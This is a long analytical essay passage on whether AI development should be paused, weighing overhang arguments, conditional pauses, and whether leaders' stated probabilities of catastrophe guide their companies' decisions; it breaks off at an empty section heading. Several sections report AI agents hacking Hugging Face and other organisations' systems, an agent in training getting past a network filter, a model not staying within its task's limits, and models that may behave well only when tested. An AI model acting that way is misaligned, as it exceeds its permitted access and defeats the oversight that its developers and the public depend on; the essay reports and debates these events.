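People may also fit their beliefs about politics to the work they have already chosen. Running an AI company is easier for someone who believes the race cannot be stopped, and campaigners have a similar reason to believe it can. Hassabis is an exception, since he leads an AI company but would apparently welcome a pause that included everyone. He keeps building because no such pause exists. Amodei gives a different condition, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

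## What a pause would do to the risk

Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The second objection would stand even if every government signed a treaty. Whether it is a good objection depends on what people could do with the extra time, and he has recently changed his mind about that.

### Amodei's change of mind

In 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thought slowing down to work on their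 alignment was like trying to study human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

An example with invented numbers illustrates his point. In this example, the risk is 20%, and safety research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year if researchers can study only 2023's models, but 25% if they can study today's. A two-year pause in 2023 would then have cut the risk to 19.2%, while the same pause now would cut it to about 11.3%.

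Amodei was right to save the pause if the world will only tolerate one. If it would tolerate two, the early one would have reduced the risk a little further, and both together would bring it down to 10.8%. People who wanted to stop in 2023 could add that some of the necessary work never depended on strong models. Ansari estimates that engineers would finish tamper-resistant chips between 2028 and 2031 if they had started in 2023, and will finish between 2032 and 2035 if they start in 2027.

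In an online debate in 2023, one contributor put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% and wrote that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, the world would have paused then. He had not believed this a few years earlier, and he changed his mind partly for the reason Amodei gave three years later. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. Researchers can surely learn more from today's models than they could from GPT-4, so he and Amodei could both be right about what they saw. But people close to Anthropic already knew the argument for using a pause to study models, at a time when Amodei saw no use for one.

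### What builds up while training stops

The usual objection to any pause is that it would only store up progress. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so when the pause ended, developers could train a much larger model than any before it. People call this unused capacity an overhang. Without a pause, developers learn about new problems from each model before the next one arrives. An overhang would replace several of those steps with one jump, so they would have fewer chances to find problems along the way.

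How bad this is depends on how quickly chips and methods keep improving during the pause. Call that speed g, as a share of the normal speed. After a pause of T years, development jumps ahead by gT years of normal progress, and dangerous systems arrive (1 − g)T years later than they otherwise would. For a two-year pause:

| Speed of progress during the pause (g) | Jump when it ends | Delay to dangerous systems |
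|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 months of progress | None |
| 50% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10% | About 2 months | About 22 months |

In the first row, the pause does harm because dangerous systems arrive on the same day as they would have without it, and safety researchers miss two years of intermediate models they could have studied.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI argued that a hardware overhang, in which chips pile up during a pause and AI advances rapidly once it ends, is a fantasy. She said that data centres buy most of the best chips, and manufacturers would not keep making them just to store them. Engineers would take other jobs, and some would never come back. She cited a study by the research group AI Impacts that looked for overhangs in other technologies and didn't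 really find any, though she admitted that relevant evidence is hard to get. She was less sure about algorithms, and her interviewer suggested that some are so widely useful that people would keep improving them anyway.

Since then, her point about chips has held up better than her point about people. Engineers who lose their jobs may leave the field, but the AI systems that now do part of the research will still be available when the pause ends, and they could keep working during it unless somebody stopped them. A pause that covered only training runs might therefore achieve very little.

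In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modeled a six-week delay during which other research continued. He estimated that it would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true delay is slightly longer. In the terms of the table, the median estimate puts g at about 94%. A global pause would last longer than six weeks, and researchers would eventually run short of new models to test their ideas on, so g would probably fall. Even so, the estimate suggests that a useful pause has to cover research as well as training, and research would be harder for inspectors to monitor.

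Two schemes could soften the jump. The contributor who wanted the world to pause in 2023 imagined a series of small advances, each followed by a pause until people understood how to go a little further safely. Governments could also hold the size of training runs fixed and let methods improve. Training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the computing needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. If only the methods kept improving, progress that would have taken five years would take about twelve. Both schemes need an authority strong enough to restrict the use of existing chips for as long as the scheme lasts.

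### Safety research without stronger models

One opponent of a pause said in 2023 that alignment researchers had already been through something like one. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran toy experiments. The opponent thought this research had been pretty bad and that alignment work was almost inseparable from capabilities work.

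Elmore finds it suspicious that the approach that requires building ever larger models also earns the companies billions. Employees enjoy working with the models and get a feeling of progress that theory rarely gives them. She wants researchers to exhaust the other approaches first, such as designs meant to be safe from the start, although she says she is no expert on them. If people can learn how to make AI safe only by building dangerous systems, she told the Future of Life Institute, that may already be an admission that the systems are too dangerous to build. She repeated a comparison of this approach to clearing a minefield by stepping forward to see whether anything explodes.

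The money gives outsiders a reason to check the companies' reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong. Amodei's gold mine is a better answer to the objection. If the current models hold an almost endless supply of insight, researchers can spend a year or two on them without needing a new one. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he would have them do:

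- fix weaknesses in monitoring, data management, training environments and sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers test models)
- improve alignment methods
- work on interpretability, which tries to reveal what happens inside a model
- build better tests.

Developers could do much of this with models they already have. The objection was strong in 2023 and is fairly weak now against a short pause. It is still serious against a pause of several decades, because researchers would eventually exhaust even the large amount they can learn from current models, and the problems of a superintelligence may not show up in anything much weaker.

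Amodei's November proposal is meant to give safety researchers both time and access to new models. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors' capabilities. Safety researchers could presumably use the model at once, which would give them a head start. Lifland likes the idea but doubts it would gain much time. He projects that even if the rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Amodei had hoped for a year or two. Under his plan, a regulator could extend the waiting period, and would apparently have to extend it a lot to achieve that delay.

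### Stopping now or at a warning sign

If researchers learn more from stronger models, it may be best to pause as late as is safe. A researcher at an AI laboratory, writing anonymously in the 2023 debate, argued for a conditional pause for this reason. Regulators would test each model for dangerous abilities, and development would stop once a model passed a set threshold. The threshold might be, for example, completing 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. Development would resume when the developer could show that the danger would not materialise.

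The researcher expected several advantages over stopping at once. Safety teams would have better models to study, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade the public to accept a longer pause. The rule would also be easier to pass, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing, and most people can agree not to build a system that tests have shown to be very dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, another paper from that period, proposed that all frontier developers stop certain research after such a finding. By then, outside evaluators had tested GPT-4 and the first two Claude models without finding sufficiently dangerous abilities, but *Coordinated Pausing* noted that it was unclear what developers should do if a later test found them.

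A contributor to *Debate series should we push for a pause on the development* replied that pausing is "a social process" and can't be done instantly. Winning public support, passing laws and signing agreements could all take a long time, so it would be unwise to begin only when tests show danger. Elmore also argues for starting early, because of the overhang. If existing chips and methods are almost enough to build a dangerous system when a pause begins, anyone with a slightly better idea could still build one. A pause therefore needs a safety margin, and the larger the overhang, the earlier it has to start.

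Events in 2026 partly supported each side. The laboratory researcher had predicted that clearer evidence would increase the will to slow down, and the attack on Hugging Face did increase it. Leaders who had not signed the 2023 letter asked for a slower pace, and their companies briefly stopped some work. But no government had prepared a pause, and several companies had already weakened the promises that might have triggered one.

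The tests have also become harder to trust. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei is concerned powerful models may evade assessments. A model that behaves well only during tests would never trigger the pause. If the tests catch four dangerous models in five, a fifth of the danger remains no matter how good the pause is. The laboratory researcher had thought a cautious enough trigger could make this problem tiny, which was a reasonable hope when models were too simple to notice a test.

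Amodei now wants similar checkpoints, at which a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could go further. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects decisions to block a particular model to remain contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap has the great advantage that it can be enforced without knowing whether a model is dangerous, but it also slows harmless work.

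### When only the careful stop

The contributor who wanted the whole world to pause in 2023 was unsure about campaigning for it because he thought the campaign might produce only a partial pause. Researchers would then move from countries that had stopped to countries that hadn't. Badly written rules would rely on an honour system, so people worried about the risk would leave the field while the rest raced ahead.

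Suppose careful developers would run a 15% risk of catastrophe and careless ones 35%, and the careful ones have a 75% chance of building advanced AI first. The overall risk is 20%. If only the careful developers pause, and their chance of being first falls to 50%, the overall risk rises to 25%. Their research during the pause must then cut everyone's risk by a fifth to bring the overall risk back to 20%. If research removes 25% of the risk a year, that takes about nine months. But if the careless developers ignore the research, the careful ones must cut their own risk from 15% to 5% to get the same result.

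In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader objected that the paper's argument assumes arms control is impossible. Another asked how likely a moratorium was when the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and Israel all describe AI as a strategic technology they must have. They were arguing about whether a pause is feasible, since a pause that binds everyone does not change who develops advanced AI first.

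Amodei says an extra year or two would make a great difference, and he wants to gain it without giving up the American lead. But Chinese models are only about seven months behind, by Epoch AI's estimate, so America would gain well under a year even if it used its whole lead for safety. China might slow down too if it mainly follows the American frontier, and Amodei also counts on export controls to hold it back. If these don't slow China enough, he needs its agreement to get that much time. Lifland also thinks China's agreement is needed, because he believes that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead America has. His team would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

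### A pause that does not end

Another contributor to the 2023 debate worried that a pause might last too long. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. Although scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, other pauses led to longer restrictions. The 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and the three-month moratorium that Germany announced after the 2011 Fukushima accident became a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

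He thought an AI pause would tend to follow the German example. If a system might hide its intentions, nobody can prove that it is safe, so a pause that ends only on proof of safety may never end. The overhang makes this worse, because the longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump in capabilities that governments would risk by lifting it.

Meanwhile, the pause would get harder to enforce. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and a decade of such progress would offset even an elevenfold rise in chip prices caused by a ban on new hardware. He also cited an estimate of the brain's computing power which implied that developers might eventually train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which then cost around $1 million. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted two years later would allow training runs up to that size. He concluded that maintaining a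 pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, whose effects on political culture might outlast it, as the effects of communist rule have in eastern Germany.

The anonymous laboratory researcher agreed that enforcement would require a police state if hardware and research kept advancing, but thought that banning both would be a lot easier. Scher and colleagues would ban the research. In *Debate series should we push for a pause on the development*, a supporter of a pause was less confident and conceded that nobody knew how to keep one going for more than a few years.

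Elmore is comfortable with a very long pause, and suggested that humanity might take even a century to make the technology safe. She said that campaigners don't owe the companies a list of conditions for starting again. She is right that developers should carry the burden of proof, but everyone else bound by a pause could reasonably ask how it would end. One answer she gave was that she would feel much better about going ahead if humanity had explored the alternatives and then voted, in a truly representative way, to take the risk.

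An indefinite halt is now a legislative proposal, since the Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay on the night it was published, saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The ban would still face the enforcement problem, but it targets only one class of system, so people could keep the AI they already use, which might make a long ban easier to tolerate.

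### Three reasons for saying 20%

Three people who each put the risk at 20% may expect different things from the same pause because they expect different catastrophes. The first fears misalignment but thinks patient engineering will remove a quarter of the remaining risk each year. The second thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone unless somebody first makes a scientific breakthrough, and puts the chance of that breakthrough at 4% a year. The third mainly fears that an authoritarian government will use AI to take permanent control, and thinks the surveillance needed to enforce a pause would add half a percentage point to that risk each year.

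| Main fear | Risk with no pause | After a two-year global pause | After a ten-year global pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment that engineering can fix | 20% | 11.3% | 1.1% |
| Misalignment that needs a breakthrough | 20% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| Authoritarian control | 20% | 21% | 25% |

The first person gets most of what she wants from a short pause. The second gains so little from a two-year pause that he should ask for one lasting decades or none at all. The third would oppose a global pause and object even more strongly to one that China ignored.

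Amodei resembles both the first and third people. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence theory of alignment", meaning that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he sees no argument that they will keep doing so. A person who believes safeguards will keep working, and who fears what the Chinese government might do with AI, has good reason to want a modest slowdown that keeps America ahead, which is roughly what Amodei proposes.

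Lifland's disagreement with Amodei may be narrower than it looks. Suppose that "greatly reducing" the risk in a year or two means halving it in two years. At that rate, cutting it from 20% to 1% would take nearly nine years. Amodei could be right about the first two years, and Lifland could still be right that it would take many more to make the risk "very small", as Amodei says the right choices would. A year or two would be enough only if safety research sped up a great deal, perhaps because AI systems did most of it. Lifland has considered plans to use AI this way, calls them nebulous, and still doesn't think the world is a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence.

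People who think a breakthrough is necessary also worry less about which company gets there first. In Mowshowitz's summary, Scott Alexander argues that careful companies should stop alone only if alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race. Someone who expects engineering to work would see a careful company dropping out as a serious loss.

Each of the three could also move towards another's position without changing their estimate of the risk. If research on today's models stalled for two years, the first person might start to think like the second. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic cannot build AI safely, and such a stall ought to trigger that promise, but Mowshowitz complains that Amodei hasn't explained why he thinks he would notice.

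## Whether stated probabilities guide action or serve as public communication

Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic cannot build AI safely assumes that his beliefs about the danger decide what his company does. People make the same assumption whenever they treat a p(doom) as the reason for a strategy. It may be wrong, because a stated probability can relate to its speaker's conduct in three ways:

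- A guiding estimate is sincere, and the speaker would act differently if it rose or fell far enough.
- An idle estimate is also sincere, but the speaker would do the same at 5% as at 50%.
- A strategic estimate is one the speaker gives for its effect on an audience, such as investors, voters or recruits.

One person can fit more than one of these three descriptions. A researcher might choose her job based on her sincere estimate, then round it up on television. Still, each description leads us to expect different things.

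| Evidence | Guiding estimate | Idle estimate | Strategic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Match public ones | Match public ones | Differ, in whichever direction suits the audience |
| Legal documents | The company discloses the risk | The company discloses the risk | The company discloses the risk if its lawyers advise it |
| Costs | The speaker accepts losses because of the belief | The speaker avoids losses | The speaker accepts only losses that pay off later |
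| Decisions | Change when the estimate changes | Stay the same | Follow the audience |

Private statements can show whether people believe the probabilities they give in public, but only their decisions and what they give up can show whether those estimates guide their actions.

### Private fears and public figures

In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear privately. Marks added that the more senior employees are, the more worried they generally are, according to Axios. If both are right, some executives do speak for effect, but they do it to reassure people. Their public estimates would then be too low. (Hinton's usual public figure is also lower than his own, though he explains that as deference to other people's opinions.)

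Coxon named nobody, so this is hearsay. Axios' own reporters give it some support, having spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". Kokotajlo told Reuters that many former colleagues had written to him privately since the attack on Hugging Face. But worried people are the most likely to write to Kokotajlo, and anyone who talks to a reporter expects to influence a story.

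The testimonials that Palisade Research collected are public videos by volunteers, so they can't show what people say in private. The participants said their concerns were sincere and not marketing, but insincere people would say that too. The Standard reports that they also criticized their employers, saying AI companies celebrate the staff who build new models more than those who urge caution. This criticism is better evidence that the videos weren't marketing, because a company would be unlikely to include it in planned advertising.

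Musk's legal fight with OpenAI also made some private messages public, including Altman's May 2015 email to Musk about building AI before Google did. Three months earlier, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His private and public statements therefore roughly matched, and OpenAI did not yet exist, so it had no product to advertise. But the email was also a pitch to a rich man known to fear AI, and Musk alleged in his 2024 complaint against OpenAI that Altman had preyed on that fear.

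The email contains no probability. Altman's belief that AI was coming anyway seems to have led him to build it.

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages list risks, and that the company warns in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Earlier in the year SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which draws on Reuters' report of a September draft, few if any companies had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction.

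The warning in the prospectus is weak evidence of belief, although it looks stronger than a post on X because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The law punishes a company for leaving out a serious risk and hardly ever for including one. The law firm Cooley tells companies that a thorough list of risks can reduce their legal liability. In 2024 Meta, Microsoft and Google all warned investors about AI, and Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) noted that companies often use risk sections to prevent shareholder lawsuits. Meta said it could not guarantee that other people wouldn't misuse its AI, but it didn't say how likely its executives thought misuse was.

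Lawyers also have a reason to make the warnings vivid. According to Katten, another law firm, a court protected the software company MongoDB's forecasts because its warnings were specific to its business and not boilerplate. The statute that protected MongoDB does not cover a company's first sale of shares, but courts apply a similar principle there.

Suppose that leaders who believe in the risk would include such a warning 95% of the time. Leaders who privately think it is nonsense might include it 90% of the time, if their chief executive has said 25% in public and a plaintiff could quote him. A reader who was 50% confident that Anthropic's leaders were sincere should then move to about 51%. The warning could help the company after a smaller accident, though not after extinction, when nobody would be left to sue. Much of the list of risks concerns smaller accidents. Boston 25 News' *Risks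 spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage in which a serious incident, even one involving another company's AI, brings public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

Anthropic's S-1 filing is better evidence of what the company plans to do than its leaders' stated probabilities are. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Its leaders intend to go through the stage of development they have called the most dangerous, whatever they think the risk is.

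### What people have given up

Giving up a lot of money is usually better evidence of belief than a warning that costs nothing. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Forlini writes that he gave the shares up, while Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* says that he had not been there long enough to own them. Either way, he would have owned them if he had stayed. Few people would leave then even if they believed what he wrote, but far fewer would if they didn't. If leaving is ten times rarer among people who don't believe it, a reader who was 50% sure that Coxon was sincere should now be 91% sure.

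Coxon has also gained something. Gizmodo notes that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and that he may write independent commentary or work for an auditing agency. He surely has more choices than before. But he could hardly have known that his thread would get more than 100 million views, since similar warnings had attracted far less attention.

Kokotajlo took a clearer risk in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. The New York Times reported this in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024), which also gave his p(doom) at the time as 70%. OpenAI then backed down and let him keep the shares. His willingness to lose them so that he could speak freely fits well with an estimate that guides action.

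These acts are evidence about the people who left. The people who stayed are harder to test, because a high salary and a sincere wish to make AI safer would both keep a researcher at Anthropic. Someone can truly believe in a 10% chance of extinction and carry on with an ordinary life, though critics sometimes argue otherwise. A 10% risk over ten years should change most private decisions only a little. Money saved for 2036, for instance, keeps about nine tenths of its expected usefulness. Soares, who puts the risk above 50%, has stopped saving for retirement.

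Some critics even say that people who really believed in a high p(doom) would be attacking data centres. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke explains why these people build AI instead. Many of them think that humanity needs an aligned superintelligence to survive in the long run, that somebody will build a superintelligence soon, and that the first to succeed could stop everyone else. A person who believes all this can act on a high p(doom) by working harder to build AI.

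A company can accept costs too. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. That is a small share for a company whose chief executive put the chance of disaster at 25%. But some safety research needs little computing, so safety might make up a larger share of Anthropic's spending on staff. The prospectus describes safety work as resource-intensive but does not state how much the company spends on it.

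### What made the companies stop

OpenAI and Anthropic made real sacrifices in 2026 by stopping or delaying some of their work. If their leaders' estimates of the probability of catastrophe guided those decisions, one would expect the companies to mention the estimates when explaining the decisions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August measures, which mostly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* covers the September pause. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra.

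| Decision in 2026 | Reported reason |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks (August) | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks (August) | Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests |
| OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent in training had got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot |
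| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (November) | It wanted to improve security and alignment first |

The Associated Press instead attributed OpenAI's September pause to the company's agents having probed American government websites over the summer. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) says only that the shelved model did badly in safety evaluations, and adds that Altman had signalled that OpenAI would delay its own share sale because of growing safety risks.

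None of the reported reasons is a probability of catastrophe. The companies reacted to things that had already happened or that testers had seen.

A defender could say that this is how a guiding estimate ought to work. People can't measure p(doom) directly, but they can revise their estimates when something alarming happens. Suppose a manager puts the risk at 20% and thinks an attack like the one on Hugging Face is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The attack should raise her estimate to about 33%. If her threshold for stopping training were 30%, she would stop, and the public would hear only about the attack.

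No company has published the probability of catastrophe at which it would stop or start again. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Other industries do have such numbers. American aviation regulators, for example, expect manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can ask for this because engineers can test components and count failures, which nobody can yet do for a superintelligence.

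In November, Amodei wrote that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He didn't specify a probability of disaster at which it would stop. Someone who put that probability at 90% could still believe that building AI safely was possible, so the promise, read literally, would not oblige Anthropic to stop even at that estimate.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a stronger promise that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Because the promise requires confidence in safety, a 90% chance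 of catastrophe would clearly rule out going ahead, and a 25% chance probably would too. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as making any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will slow down a little on its own. It is unknown whether it would hold back for a year while OpenAI carried on, and Amodei hasn't said what would count as confidence.

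So the companies' decisions look more like what one would expect if their probability estimates did not guide them. Builders may still care a great deal about the danger without using their overall estimate to decide what to do. In the earlier example of the builder and the campaigner, the builder's p(doom) could rise by several points without changing her best choice, while a new belief about her company's effect would reverse it. A fairer question for builders like her is what evidence would convince them that their own work makes things worse, and few have answered it.

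### Whether doom sells

Many people outside the AI industry think its warnings are advertising. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents and predictions of disaster generate press and impress potential investors. Other critics told Axios that the companies also want regulation that would favour them as the dominant firms.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues a subtler version, in which a warning can be sincere and still work as a sales pitch, whether or not the speaker intends it. Companies that want record valuations need investors to think their technology is immensely powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation suggests that it can also do commercially useful work.

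In her Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) asks whether the CEOs' warnings are hype and points out that the same people may profit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety. But she thinks speculating about what billionaires believe would be a waste of time. She mainly argues that talk of extinction lets them avoid addressing the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

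Lennard's charge is about the effect of the warnings, so proof that they were sincere would not answer it. But if executives hoped to distract the public or to get friendly regulation, they had little success. About two weeks after Coxon's thread, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. People can also worry about extinction and data centres at the same time. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, a piece in The Nation from the same side of politics as Lennard, treats the summer's hacking incidents as good reasons to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

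The claim that warnings of doom impress investors is easier to check. Goedecke objects that the beliefs are much older than the products. Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on how superintelligent AI could destroy all human life since at least 2008. That is strong evidence that the researchers are sincere, though a marketing department can still make use of sincere beliefs. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, who also need investors to believe in AI, have mostly played down the risk of extinction, which would be odd if warnings were a reliable way to raise money.

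Anthropic's prospectus is perhaps the best evidence against the charge. If warnings of doom impressed investors, the company should have dwelt on them there. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher quoted by the Los Angeles Times, thought small investors had every reason to question whether models that misbehave could support such growth.

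Anthropic's share sale still raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares opened 34% above the offer price on the first day. This doesn't show that the warnings helped. An investor who takes extinction seriously has no reason to prefer other shares, since those would be worthless too. Even a large risk of extinction can therefore barely affect Anthropic's value relative to other companies, whereas a hacking scandal or a new law could affect it a lot.

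Other critics reject profit as the motive. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thinks the companies could stop building their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on expected revenue. He guesses that they continue because of an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. Anthropic's prospectus describes self-improving AI as necessary to keep up with its rivals, so the company seems to disagree with him about the revenue. Ideology and profit may well both encourage the companies to keep building these agents.

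Campaigners have incentives as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on spreading the message that AI could wipe out humanity. Campaign groups need donations, authors sell books, and alarming estimates spread further than cautious ones. Critics of the warnings also have readers and subscribers to please. An incentive gives people a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true, so it can lower our trust in the claim but can't show that it is false.

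If incentives distort the stated probabilities, they probably lead builders who are about to sell shares to sound calmer than they feel, and campaigners to sound more alarmed. Amodei gave his 25% in 2025, more than a year before the sale, and in his November essay he wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. If the numbers are distorted in this way, the real difference between builders' and campaigners' estimates may be smaller than the published one, which would make their opposite strategies harder to explain by p(doom) alone.

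### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

A number may also fail to guide action because nobody should rely on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability:

1. From past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. But there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and nothing similar enough to stand in for them.
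2. From a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path. Nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop.
3. From personal judgement, which is all that remains. The judgements differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with excellent forecasting records was 0.38%.

A good record in ordinary forecasting doesn't settle who is right, because it's hard to measure skill at predicting rare events. Forecasters commonly score themselves by the square of their error. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% loses 0.0001 points and a forecast of 0.01% loses almost nothing. It would take thousands of such questions to distinguish a careful forecaster from one who exaggerates the risk a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to choose policies that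 make sense across a wide range of estimates. They also think a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of a number that reasonable citizens can reject.

One reply is that governments can't avoid having a view. A government that lets companies train whatever they like is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, even if no official has written down a figure. The objection also applies to low estimates. If 25% is a guess, so is 0.38%, and a minister who distrusts both has no more reason to be reassured than alarmed.

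Another reply is that a stated probability expresses a judgement, not a measurement. In *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Scott Alexander argued that a number expresses a judgement more clearly than a word like "unlikely", and that it need not convey how much evidence the person giving it has. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But a newspaper reader cannot tell that from the number, and may take it for the same kind of figure as a jet engine's failure rate.

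A very rough estimate can be enough for some decisions. Irving used to give his as 10 to 90%. If the highest risk worth taking is 2%, Aaronson's figure, that whole range is too high, and Irving can oppose going ahead without a more precise estimate. The same range doesn't settle whether to go ahead if the highest acceptable risk is 35%, as in Jones's most favourable case without longer lives. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against people who would tolerate a large risk, because they need an accurate number.

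There is also more evidence now than in 2024. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in a passage quoted by The Nation. This is another personal judgement, but it concerns an actual event that others can examine. Such incidents could eventually supply some of the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing, though many small escapes may be of little help in predicting whether a much more capable system would succeed.

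The companies already act somewhat as the two critics recommend, since they paused in response to incidents and test results. PauseAI's case for a halt also doesn't depend on an exact probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject a halt and would rather have governments make society more resilient to whatever AI does. They and PauseAI disagree about what to do when nobody knows the risk, and a more accurate p(doom) might not bring them closer to agreement.

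## What surveys and changes of position show

If better estimates would not bring people together, researchers should be able to find out what divides them. They can survey the same people about how dangerous AI is and what they would do about it. They can also study people who changed strategy while their p(doom) stayed about the same, since whatever else changed in those people's thinking is a likely cause.

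### Researchers who see a 10% risk and don't want to slow down

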